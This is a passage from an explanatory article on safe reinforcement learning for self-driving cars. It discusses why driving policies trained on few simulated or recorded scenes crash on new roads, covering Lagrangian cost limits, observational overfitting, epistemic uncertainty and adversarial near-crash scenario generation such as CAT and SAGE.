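The MetaDrive paper, released in 2021 and published in a journal in March 2023, reports both numbers. It repeats the safety generalisation experiment and finds the same pattern as in PGDrive. It also tests policies trained with a range of methods on unseen roads, with a cost limit of 1 for the constrained methods. Besides reward shaping and the Lagrangian method, these methods include constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, and behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions.

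| Method | Test cost | Success rate | Cost per completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 1% | about 100 |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% | 8.1 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% | 3.8 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71% | 2.7 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 3.33 | 21% | 16.1 |
| SAC, reward shaping | 3.38 | 80% | 4.2 |

The last column shows the cost divided by the success rate. This equals a method's total cost over all its drives, divided by the number of drives that reach the destination.

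Behaviour cloning has the lowest cost in the table and is the only method within the limit of 1, but it reaches its destination only once in 100 attempts. Its cost of exactly 1.00 may come from driving off the road. According to MetaDrive's current documentation, leaving the road has its own cost and can end the episode even in the safety tasks, where crashes do not. If the tests used the same rules, a car that drove straight off the road every time, before hitting anything, would score about 1, and its low cost would reflect how little it drove.

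CPO had the next lowest cost (1.71 ± 1.02) and a success rate of 21% ± 29 percentage points. Its results varied too much between runs to show that it is safer than the Lagrangian methods. The two Lagrangian methods had nearly the same cost (1.90 ± 0.44 for SAC and 1.82 ± 0.33 for PPO), but SAC completed far more drives.

The Lagrangian method keeps its advantage when cost and success are considered together. With SAC, it cut the test cost by 44% compared with reward shaping. The total reward hardly changed, at 324 against 327, although the success rate fell from 80% to 71%. With PPO, it cut the cost by 45% and more than doubled the success rate. Both reductions are close to the 50% in the PGDrive experiment, and at least the one with PPO cannot be explained by the car not driving, since it succeeded more often.

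On new roads, the average costs of all three constrained methods were between 71% and 90% above the limit. SAC with the Lagrangian method is the clearest case, because Li and colleagues report that it satisfied the constraint during training, yet its cost averaged 1.90 in the test. If a point of reward is worth about a metre, as in PGDrive, these drives covered roughly 300 metres, which works out to one unit of cost about every 160 metres on roads where the simulator deliberately places many obstacles.

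The PPO rows probably make PPO look worse than it is, because training was short. All the methods that learned by driving had 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of simulated time, whereas PPO had up to 10 million steps in the first PGDrive experiment. Short training favours SAC, which reuses its experience, and PPO's success rates might well have been higher with more steps.

The cost per completed drive has weaknesses too. It is undefined for a car that never arrives, and it counts a timeout and driving off the road as equally bad. When the success rate is as low as 1%, rounding alone can change the result greatly. The measure combines the two published columns but does not replace them.

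### Later tests in the same simulators

Both papers showing that test cost falls with the number of generated scenes come from one research group, and MetaDrive builds its roads with the same Block Incremental Generation algorithm as PGDrive. Repeating the result in MetaDrive makes it less likely to be an accident of training, but can't rule out an effect of the generator. For example, obstacles might be much denser than on ordinary roads. In MetaDrive's documentation, a map of five curves has 12 obstacles with the obstacle setting at 0.1, and 27 at the maximum of 1. A policy has to weave between them constantly, and it could need quite a different number of scenes to learn that than to learn to pass an occasional parked van.

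The experiments also leave open how network size affects generalisation. They varied the scenes and the learning algorithm but used one modest set-up, with fewer than 300 numbers as input. A larger network could generalise better, or it could memorise a small set of roads more thoroughly.

Later experiments in the simulators don't always test the same thing. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), from the same group, kept training and test scenes separate, with 100 for training and 50 for testing. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains a car that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, used the same road for training and testing and changed only the positions of the vehicles between episodes. It also counted leaving the road as a cost.

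In that test, the SafeDreamer car always reached its destination, with an average cost of 2.2, while PPO with reward shaping arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. The difference is impressive for avoiding other vehicles on a familiar road, but the test didn't measure driving on a new one. The 14.1 also isn't comparable with the 3.33 that PPO with reward shaping scored in the MetaDrive table, even though the simulator and the name of the method are the same. Before comparing a MetaDrive cost from a later paper with any other, a reader has to check which roads the car trained on and what the cost included.

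Tests on recorded traffic don't depend on a single road generator. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) uses scenes from two datasets of real driving, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, and some of its tests run a policy trained on one dataset in scenes from the other.

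## Why a policy trained on few scenes is unsafe on others

Li and colleagues measured how the cost on new roads falls as the training set grows, but their experiments don't separate the possible causes. At least four are plausible, and they probably act together. The training scenes may lack a hazard, the policy may recognise scenes instead of dangers, it may never have needed to be careful during training, and the cost limit may have stopped having any effect. Parts of this explanation follow from arithmetic or a theorem, and researchers have measured other parts, mostly in games. The rest is inference from how the training methods work.

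### Hazards missing from the training set

Suppose that a hazard, such as a broken-down van just past a blind bend, occurs in a fraction p of all the scenes a generator can produce. If the generator draws the training scenes independently, each one lacks the van with probability 1 − p, and all N of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)^N

If a hazard appears in 1% of scenes, the chance that it is missing from a random training set is about 90% with ten scenes, 37% with 100 and 0.004% with 1,000. These probabilities are the same for any learning method.

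The 37% also matters when interpreting experiments. Two researchers who each draw 100 scenes may get different test costs only because one set contains the van and the other doesn't. Repeating the training on the same 100 scenes would not reveal this, since every run would omit the same situations.

A single hazard soon stops being a problem as N grows. Test cost can fall much more slowly, because there are many hazards and some are far rarer than others. If hazard i occurs in a fraction p_i of scenes, a new scene contains on average

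sum over i of p_i (1 − p_i)^N

hazards that were absent from the training set. Common hazards add little to this sum because the training set almost certainly contains them, and extremely rare ones add little because the car seldom meets them. A hazard adds most when p is 1/(N + 1). After 100 training scenes, the worst hazards are therefore those that occur in about 1% of scenes, and after 1,000 they are those that occur in about 0.1%.

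The table compares two invented worlds that both average 0.3 hazards per scene. The first has 30 hazards, each occurring in 1% of scenes. The second has 10 hazards that each occur in 1% of scenes, 100 that each occur in 0.1%, and 1,000 that each occur in 0.01%.

| Training scenes | Unfamiliar hazards per new scene, equal rarity | Unfamiliar hazards per new scene, mixed rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
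| 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

Training on 1,000 scenes instead of ten removes nearly all the unfamiliar hazards in the first world but only a little over half in the second. Real roads are probably more like the second, because rare hazards are often combinations of common features. If ten features (a roundabout, a stopped van, dense traffic and so on) each occur independently in 10% of scenes, each of the 45 possible pairs occurs in 1% of scenes, each of the 120 triples in 0.1% and each of the 210 sets of four in 0.01%.

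The calculation counts absent hazards, not crashes. A policy may avoid a van it has never seen because it has learned to avoid parked cars. It may also hit a van that appeared in training, since one appearance among 1,000 scenes gives it little practice. The cost limit doesn't require more practice either. If a hazard occurs in 0.1% of scenes and causes one crash each time, it adds only 0.001 to the average training cost, far below a limit of 1 or 3.

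Missing hazards can't explain the lava results, because every training grid contained lava.

### Recognising the scene instead of the danger

A policy trained on only ten roads can learn to recognise each road and repeat what worked there. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies one form of this, in which an agent relies on details of its observations that have nothing to do with how the environment works.

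Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the on-screen timer and the clouds. On a familiar level, the elapsed time helps predict what comes next. Agents that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as other agents. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

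They also proved that training can't get rid of such a cue in a simple case, where a linear policy makes a single decision. An invented driving example shows why. Suppose that a billboard stands beside the van in the only training scene, so that the two are always equally far from the car. The policy estimates the distance to the van as

a × (distance to van) + b × (distance to billboard)

Any a and b that add up to 1 give perfect estimates in training. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network, changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the two inputs are identical in that scene. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5. On a new road with the van 20 metres away and a billboard 80 metres away, the policy estimates 50 metres and brakes too late. A second training scene with the billboard somewhere else would have pushed b towards zero.

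There is no such proof for neural networks, but there are measurements relevant to the question of network size, which the PGDrive experiments left open. In several of the tasks that Song and colleagues constructed, deeper or wider networks generalised better. In one test they showed the networks only irrelevant features, so that memorising was the only way to succeed. The smallest of three image networks memorised 30 levels, while the largest couldn't memorise two. So a bigger driving network would not necessarily memorise more, but size alone does not ensure good generalisation. When Song and colleagues trained a range of large image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels, most earned the full score of 10 in training, but none earned more than about 6.5 on new levels.

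The layout of a scene can also identify it, so removing the billboards would not be enough. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a level that is the only one in the training set with two enemies before the first platform. An agent that has seen both enemies can identify the level and play the rest from memory, like a speed-runner who has memorised a game to finish it as fast as possible.

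Bertran and colleagues proved that when training reuses a finite set of levels, the best policy in training can be one that memorises those levels and does poorly elsewhere. Their toy example works like a slot machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one good lever pays out on 90% of turns and 100 bad levers each pay out on 10%. Each training level fixes the results, so levers 7, 31 and 80 might pay out on the first turn every time the agent plays that level. Some lever pays out on practically every turn, so an agent that has memorised the results wins practically every turn, while one that always pulls the good lever wins only 90%. On a new level, the results change, and the memorised sequence consists mostly of bad levers. If the agent chose at random among the paying levers in training, it now wins about 17% of turns, while always pulling the good lever still wins 90%.

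The CoinRun measurements show the same pattern, though less extremely. One agent trained on 500 levels and another on an unlimited supply:

| Agent | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500 levels | 97.4% | 74.7% |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 91.4% | 90.5% |

The agent that generalised better did worse on the 500 training levels. It was also slower there, by about 5 frames in episodes of 45 to 50 frames, although this difference varied widely between levels. Choosing between the two agents by their training results would therefore favour the one that generalised worse. Bertran and colleagues describe the risks that a memorising agent can take, such as making a running jump knowing that the landing point is safe.

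Bertran and colleagues then tried to prevent level-specific tricks. They divided the 500 levels among ten policies but gathered all the experience with the average of the ten, so a trick that worked on only a few levels was seldom used. The share of levels solved rose to 82.3% on new levels and fell slightly on training levels. The method also penalised large network weights, but that penalty alone had almost no effect on new levels. This is fairly good evidence that the tricks partly caused the failures on new levels.

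They also derived a limit on the average gap between the score on N training levels and the score on all levels:

average gap ≤ √(2C² × M / N)

Here C is the range of possible scores and M is the mutual information between the policy and its training levels, which measures how much information the policy contains about those levels. The limit on the gap falls with more training levels and rises as the policy memorises more detail about them. With 500 levels and scores that span 10 points, the formula guarantees an average gap of at most one point only if M is below about 3.6 bits. A neural network can store vastly more than that, so the formula is more useful for showing how these two factors affect the limit than for calculating its size.

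The PGDrive policies saw no clouds or billboards, so they had less opportunity to rely on the kind of cue found in Sonic. But their 240 distance readings describe the surroundings in detail, and a few of them are probably enough to tell ten roads apart. The same seed also reproduces the same traffic. If a blind bend has been clear on every drive, slowing down for it only loses reward, so the policy learns not to slow down. Li and colleagues did not test what their policies had memorised, so this explanation remains an inference for driving.

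### Caution that training never rewards

Even a policy that has learned its task well will sometimes be wrong in a new scene, and it should allow for this in how it acts. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) uses a guessing game to show why ordinary training doesn't teach this. The agent sees a small picture of an item of clothing and must choose its type from ten labels. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses one point and guesses again at the same picture. The game ends after a correct guess or 20 attempts.

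Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess at a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the game ended. It did better on new pictures if it guessed at random after a first mistake, or if it worked through the labels from most to least likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The agent that repeats its guess loses 20 points on each of the others, which averages 2 points per picture across all new pictures. The agent that switches to random guesses loses about 0.9 on average, and the agent that eliminates labels one at a time loses 0.5, even if it has no idea which of the remaining nine is most likely. On the training pictures, all three agents guess correctly at once and lose nothing, so training gives no reason to prefer elimination, however long it continues.

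The formal version of this argument uses a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a task where the agent can't see part of the state. In the game, the picture fully determines the correct label, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. What the agent lacks is the rule that connects new pictures to labels, because many different rules fit the 10,000 examples. Ghosh and colleagues treat the true rule as a hidden part of the state and call the result an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, the process draws a possible world M from those that fit the training data D, in proportion to how likely each one is. The agent then acts in that world without knowing which one it is in. The score of a policy π is

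J(π) = average of J_M(π) over worlds M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the total reward that π would earn in world M. Ghosh and colleagues proved that this equals the expected score in the test, provided that the probabilities assigned to the worlds before training were right. The best policy for new scenes is thus the one that does best on average across all the worlds that the car might be in. Ordinary training looks for the policy that does best in the training scenes, where the agent can learn exactly what happens.

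Two of their proofs show how much these policies can differ. The table restates one of them as a driving example, in which a car has to get past an obstruction and worlds A and B are equally likely.

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pass on the right | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice for a car that can't tell the two worlds apart and can only react to what it sees at that moment, but in each world another choice is better. If the policy can recognise each training scene, it learns to pass on the left in some and on the right in others. It never learns to wait, because a better action was available in every training scene.

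The other proof considers an action that earns 1 point in 99% of possible worlds and loses 150 in the rest. Its average is 0.99 − 1.5 = −0.51. A policy that tosses a coin between this action and doing nothing, which earns 0, averages about −0.26. Acting at random is therefore better than following the policy that is optimal in 99% of worlds. Many driving risks are similar. For example, taking a blind bend at full speed saves a second almost every time but occasionally causes a crash.

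Training on few scenes discourages a policy from gathering information, just as it discourages waiting. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters, either by reading a map or by looking through the windows of each enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so looking through windows only wastes time. In a new zoo it will misread some maps, and looking may well be more reliable. Similarly, a car can gather information at a junction with a poor view by edging forward, but a policy that has memorised what is around the corner in each training scene gains nothing there by doing so.

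A larger penalty for crashes wouldn't necessarily restore the policy's caution. If the policy can avoid every training crash by memorising where the obstacles are, it never incurs the penalty. Random actions can't replace caution in general either. SAC rewards varied actions, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that such methods can do arbitrarily badly on new scenes, because the right amount of variation depends on how unsure the agent should be.

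Apart from the guessing game, the evidence again comes from video games. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of the Procgen game Maze, its reward on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. Their method, which trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises them for disagreeing, avoided this decline. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the other. These results fit the theory, but they are measurements of reward, which don't separate a loss of caution from other causes of poor performance.

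An agent with memory can also adapt during the test. In some of the tasks in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has to work out where the obstacles are from the costs it incurs. For a real car those costs are collisions, so it needs a safer source of information.

### A cost limit that no longer has any effect

The Lagrangian method might seem to guard against all this, but it measures crashes only on the training roads. Suppose that the cost limit d is 3, as in PGDrive, and the step size is 0.01, as in MetaDrive. Suppose also that the policy averages a cost of 1 on its training roads and 8 on new ones, which are invented figures. Each update then changes the penalty weight λ by

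0.01 × (1 − 3) = −0.02

If λ starts at 1, it reaches zero after 50 updates and stays there as long as the training cost remains below 3. From then on, the method maximises reward without penalising cost. The higher cost on new roads can't be detected from the training data, but if the updates had used it, λ would have risen by 0.05 each time and reached 3.5 after 50 updates.

The fall to zero follows directly from the update rule, and it isn't a malfunction. A penalty is unnecessary when the best policy already satisfies the limit, so at the ideal solution

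λ × (training cost − d) = 0

Either the training cost is exactly at the limit, or λ is zero.

It is less certain that the training cost would stay at 1. Once λ is zero, the policy takes more risks if they bring more reward. The cost may then climb past 3 and push λ up again, as in the earlier example of the hasty and careful habits. But on a handful of familiar roads, the fastest route may also be free of crashes, so riskier driving would gain nothing. The limit is therefore most likely to lose its effect when the training set is small, which is also when test cost is highest. Li and colleagues report the costs of their policies but not the values of λ, so this too is an inference.

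This is compatible with the finding that the Lagrangian method roughly halved the test cost in PGDrive, since that comparison was with reward shaping, not the limit. The method may have helped because the car learned safer habits early in training, when it crashed often and λ was probably well above zero. Those habits, such as leaving more room around obstacles, could survive after λ fell, particularly if they reduced the reward only slightly. With more training roads, the policy also has more trouble finding a fast route without crashes on every road, which would keep λ above zero for longer. Another possibility is that the fixed penalty in the reward-shaping version was too low. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed.

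In this example, a stricter limit of d = 0.5 would bring the penalty back, because a training cost of 1 would exceed the limit and λ would rise. But λ multiplies the cost on the training roads, so if the policy never crashes there, even a λ of 1,000 changes nothing. Setting λ from the cost on a separate group of roads would detect the problem, but a heavier penalty still can't teach the policy to avoid crashes that don't occur in its training.

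*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets λ using the average cost over the worst episodes instead of all episodes, and includes a proof that this gives a stronger signal when the policy violates the limit. In the earlier example of a policy with a cost of 10 on one drive in ten, the average of 1 is under the limit of 3, but the average over the worst tenth is 10, so λ would rise. In MetaDrive's traffic, the method had lower costs than the methods it was compared with. It should help with dangers that are rare in the training scenes, but not with those missing from them.

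### Whether cost generalises worse than reward

Safety is likely to transfer less well than progress along the road, because the policy receives a reward at every step but a cost only when the car hits something. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on another constrained training method, notes the same scarcity of cost signals in robot navigation tasks. In PGDrive, PPO used 30,000 steps for each round of training. If a drive takes 200 steps and the car crashes once in 100 drives, a round contains 30,000 rewards but only one or two crashes.

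Cost also changes abruptly. Suppose a car passes a van with 20 centimetres to spare on a training road, but steers 30 centimetres closer to a similar van on a new road and hits it. Its progress hardly changes, but its cost goes from 0 to 1. This contrast is sharpest in the safety experiments, where a crash doesn't end the drive.

A trained policy seldom gets into danger, so its recent drives, which are the only data PPO learns from, contain little information about danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe event, and gave its predictions to the policy as an extra input. This worked better when the network learned from the agent's past experience under many earlier policies than from the current policy's drives alone. They attribute the difference partly to the wider range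 of situations in the older data.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that learned estimates of future cost tend to be too low, a related fault that contributes to constraint violations during training. It proposes keeping a memory of unsafe states the agent has visited. Neither paper compares small and large training sets, so they support the explanation but do not show that it causes the safety gap on new roads.

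Avoiding collisions may transfer to new scenes more easily than reaching the destination, because keeping clear of whatever the lidar detects is much the same task on every road, whereas the route may include an unfamiliar junction. Mani and colleagues found that a danger predictor trained on one robot task, and then left unchanged, helped an agent learn a different task faster. A policy can also stay safe in new scenes simply because it barely moves. In one of their gridworlds, an agent that had suffered early penalties for entering water moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. It would probably stay safe on a new map too, but make no useful progress.

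The most direct evidence from driving is that safety cost and success rate both improved on new roads as Li and colleagues added training scenes. This doesn't establish which had the larger gap between training and test, and the answer would depend on the scale. If success fell from 90% in training to 60% in the test, the success rate would have dropped by a third, but the failure rate would have quadrupled from 10% to 40%. Neither change is easy to compare with a cost that rises from 1 to 8.

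A fairer comparison of cost and reward would measure both in the same unit. For each training set size, it could give the share of drives with at least one crash and the share that don't crash but still fail to arrive, on both training and test roads. The PGDrive and MetaDrive papers don't report these shares for the safety experiment, so it is still unclear whether cost generalises worse than reward.

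## Which scenes help: traffic, road layout, recorded roads and deliberate near-crashes

A set of a thousand generated roads is larger than a set of ten and also contains more kinds of situation, and the PGDrive experiments on training-set size changed both at once. Other experiments change what the scenes contain rather than simply adding more of them. Most of these measured how often the car reached its destination, and only the later ones counted crashes separately.

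### Denser traffic and slippery roads

PGDrive measures traffic density in vehicles per lane per ten metres. On 300 metres of three-lane road, a density of 0.1 means 9 vehicles, 0.4 means 36 and 0.6 means 54.

Li and colleagues trained one agent at a fixed traffic density of 0.1 and another at densities between 0 and 0.4, then tested both at densities up to 0.6. The agent trained in varied traffic consistently did better, even at 0.5 and 0.6, which were outside both agents' training ranges.

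This comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. If all densities between 0 and 0.4 were equally likely, the average was 0.2, so the second agent met twice as many vehicles as the first on average. A third agent, trained at a fixed 0.2 or 0.4, would have shown whether the variation itself mattered. The experiment was also one of the general driving tests, whose main measure was the success rate, so better results in heavy traffic probably mean fewer crashes but could also mean that the car got stuck less often.

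Li and colleagues also found that agents trained with a wheel friction coefficient of 0.6 generalised better than agents trained with 1.0. Each agent trained on a single value, so variety can't be the reason. Braking distance is a likelier one. In the simplest model, a car at speed v needs

v² / (2μg)

metres to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h that is about 14 metres with a friction of 1.0 and 24 metres with 0.6. A car that learns on the slippery surface has to brake early, which does little harm on a grippier one. A car that has learned to brake 15 metres before an obstacle will hit it when the grip falls to 0.6.

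### A hundred long maps against three hundred short ones

In the next comparison, one agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each and the other on 300 less varied maps of one block each, so both saw 300 blocks in total. Both learned to solve their training maps, but the agent trained on three-block maps did better on new three-block maps.

The short maps have only one block each, so a car trained on them never has to enter a tight curve right after leaving a roundabout, or change lanes after one junction to prepare for the next. Generating more of these maps can't add hazards that require two particular blocks in a row.

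The test favoured the winning agent because it used the same kind of map that agent had trained on. Longer drives also offer more chances to fail. An agent that gets through 90% of single blocks would complete only 73% of three-block maps, even if the joins between blocks added no difficulty. Still, the result is good evidence against treating all scenes as equally useful when counting them. It again concerns general driving performance, not safety cost.

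### Generated roads and recorded ones

MetaDrive can also rebuild roads and traffic from recordings of real driving. The recordings supply only the road layouts and the other vehicles' movements, while the learning car's sensors and physics remain simulated. In these experiments the traffic ran by log replay, meaning each vehicle repeated its recorded path and did not react to the learning car.

Li and colleagues trained SAC policies on nine sets of recorded Waymo cases, the largest with 1,000, and tested them on 100 others. As on generated roads, larger training sets gave better results on new cases. With more than 100 training cases, the test results were slightly better than the training results.

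Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because people had carefully selected the test cases, while the training cases came from raw data and included noisy and invalid ones. If one training case in ten is impossible to complete, a policy that completes 80% of valid cases scores 72% in training and 80% on a clean test set. The generalisation gap is then negative, entirely because of the difference in data quality.

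In the second experiment, Li and colleagues took the PPO policies trained on generated maps and tested them on the recorded cases. Training on more generated maps had steadily improved the policies' performance on new generated maps, but it didn't help on the recorded cases. The researchers conclude that adding data from a different distribution can't close the gap.

The roads may explain only part of the difference. Traffic on the generated maps follows the intelligent driver model, so it slows down for a car that pulls out in front of it, but replayed traffic does not react. A policy that had learned to rely on other cars braking would do badly in log replay on any road layout, and training on more generated maps with the same reactive traffic would not fix this. Testing the same policies on recorded roads with reactive traffic, which MetaDrive also supports, would separate these two explanations.

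The third experiment always used 100 training scenes, of which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% were recorded. As the recorded share rose, success on recorded test scenes increased, while success in training decreased. Li and colleagues infer that recorded scenes are harder than generated ones, though invalid scenes could also have lowered the training results. Choosing the mixture with the best training result would have meant choosing the one that did worst on recorded roads.

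Each generated scene replaced a recorded one, so this doesn't show that generated scenes are harmful. To test whether they add anything, an experimenter would have to keep 100 recorded cases and add generated maps. All three experiments measured success, so they don't show how the cost of crashes changes with the mixture.

### Turning a recording into a near-crash

Another weakness of recorded traffic is that hardly anything goes wrong in it. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about one second per hour.

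Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, a paper on closed-loop adversarial training, altered recordings to make such moments common. "Adversarial" means that the method looks for traffic that makes the policy fail, and "closed-loop" that it keeps adjusting this traffic as the policy learns. Each training episode has five steps:

1. Pick a recorded scene at random and keep its first second unchanged.
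2. Choose one vehicle as the opponent. A motion-prediction model proposes 32 paths that it might take over the next eight seconds, with a probability for each.
3. Compare each path with the learning car's last five drives through the same scene.
4. Give each path a score for how plausible it is and how likely it is to cause a collision, and select the highest.
5. Run the scene with the opponent on that path, train the policy on the result, and store the new drive for next time.

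The score of path i is

P_i × (sum over j of Q_j × 0.99^k)

where P_i is the probability of the path, Q_j is the probability that the policy gave to its actions in drive j, and k is the time step at which the two vehicles first touch. If they never touch, the drive adds zero. The factor 0.99 favours earlier collisions, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

Here are three invented paths, with ten steps per second and equal weights of 0.2 for the five drives:

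| Opponent's path | Probability | Drives it would hit | First contact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.60 | none | never | 0 |
| Cuts in closely | 0.10 | 4 of 5 | step 20 | 0.065 |
| Swerves across two lanes | 0.01 | all 5 | step 10 | 0.009 |

The method chooses the cut-in because the swerve is ten times less plausible. If the policy then learns to brake for the cut-in, and that path no longer collides with any recent drive, the cut-in's score falls to zero and the method chooses the swerve. The probabilities therefore rank the paths that cause collisions, but they don't stop the method from choosing a very unlikely path when no likelier one causes a collision.

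CAT's search is fast enough to repeat throughout training. It took about 3 seconds per scene, while an earlier generator called STRIVE took about 153. The attacks also made one pre-trained policy crash more often, in 69% of the altered test recordings compared with 14% of the originals.

### Crash rates after training on altered traffic

Zhang and colleagues divided 500 nine-second Waymo recordings into 400 for training and 100 for testing. They trained policies in four ways with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience, as SAC does. They rewarded progress, subtracted a fixed penalty for collisions, and set no cost limit. The crash rate is the share of drives in which the car hit another vehicle.

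| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary recordings | Route completed, ordinary | Crash rate, altered recordings | Route completed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks fixed before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Attacks that follow the policy (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

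CAT cut the crash rate by about a third on both kinds of test, and the car still covered as much of its route. Together, these results are much stronger evidence about safety than a success rate, because they rule out that the car crashed less merely by driving less. Training against attacks from hand-written rules also reduced crashes, but the car completed about ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues describe this policy as over-conservative.

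All four policies trained on the same 400 recordings, so the number of underlying scenes can't explain the differences. The two middle rows also show that making scenes dangerous isn't enough on its own. Attacks fixed in advance target the recorded driver's path, and they become less effective once the policy drives differently or has learned to handle them.

The results for altered traffic need some care because the policies did not face identical scenes. CAT generated a separate set of attacks against each finished policy, and one policy had trained against the same generator. On the ordinary recordings, which are the fairer test, the best policy still hit something in more than one drive in eight, even though each drive lasted only nine seconds. Some of these collisions may have happened because the replayed vehicles don't brake.

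### Attacks that no real driver would make

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, argue that searching aggressively for collisions produces vehicles that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT on similar grounds and proposes basing the attacks on real crashes.

A policy gains little from learning to avoid such vehicles, and it may become timid around normal ones. Nie and colleagues' generator, SAGE, therefore treats staying on the road as a strict requirement. It starts from a model of ordinary traffic and fine-tunes two copies, one that leans towards causing collisions and one that leans towards realistic driving. It then blends their network weights:

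θ = (1 − λ) θ_realistic + λ θ_adversarial

Here λ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how aggressive the opponent is. It is unrelated to the penalty weight in the Lagrangian method. During training, SAGE gradually raises both λ and the share of scenes that contain an attack.

When the target was a car that repeated its recorded path, SAGE at its most aggressive caused a collision in 76% of scenes, and CAT in 95%. But CAT's penalty for unnatural manoeuvres was about six times as high. Nie and colleagues then tested policies trained on each kind of traffic against every kind of attack. These are the collision rates:

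| Training traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Unaltered recordings | 44% | 45% | 46% |

In each column, the policy trained on that kind of attack has the lowest rate. A policy can overfit to a style of attack, much as it can to a set of roads. Some of the benefit carries over to other kinds of attack, since every policy trained on attacks did better than the one that wasn't. Among the policies trained on attacks, SAGE's had the rate that varied least between columns, perhaps because it trained on attacks of many strengths.

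Realism also seems to affect how cautiously a policy drives. Under SAGE's attacks, the policy trained with CAT drove 22% slower than the one trained on unaltered recordings and completed less of its route (58% against 62%). The policy trained with SAGE drove slightly faster than both and completed 69%. In the original CAT experiment, however, training on attacks increased the distance covered in altered traffic, so whether it reduces progress depends on the test.

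### Attacks that no driver could avoid

A plausible attack can still be unavoidable, for example if a vehicle in the next lane steers into the side of the car. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes teach the policy nothing useful. If every action ends in the same penalty, the reward does not favour braking over accelerating, and the policy may learn only to avoid traffic altogether.

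Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. Nobody can check every possible policy, so they test each scene with a rule-based expert that knows where each vehicle will go. The expert must avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. They then fine-tuned the motion-prediction model to prefer paths that the expert could get through safely. This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%.

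The unsolvable share is probably higher than 4% among the attacks actually used against a policy. The 4% seems to cover all candidate paths, since the counts match 32 candidates for each of the 480 recordings in the study, but CAT picks the candidate most likely to cause a crash.

The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scene is survivable. It has access to future information, so it may survive a scene in which an ordinary driver would have no warning. It mostly brakes or accelerates, so it may fail where a swerve would have worked.

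Mei and colleagues added a second change, which was to choose training scenes by how likely the current policy is to fail in them. A separate network predicts the probability of success, and the method samples each scene in proportion to one minus that probability. A scene with a predicted success of 40% thus comes up six times as often as one with 90%. The experiment used 382 Waymo recordings for training and 98 for testing, and included a new run of CAT:

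| Training traffic | Crash rate, ordinary | Cost, ordinary | Crash rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 18.7% | 0.48 | 40.3% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 0.46 | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 0.43 | 33.3% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 0.40 | 31.4% |

In this run, CAT reduced crashes in ordinary traffic by 14%, less than half the reduction Zhang and colleagues reported. Removing the unsolvable attacks lowered the crash rate by a further 1.2 percentage points, well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.6 points). Choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered it by 3 points. These results support choosing scenes this way more than they support removing unsolvable attacks, although the theoretical case for using only solvable attacks is strong.

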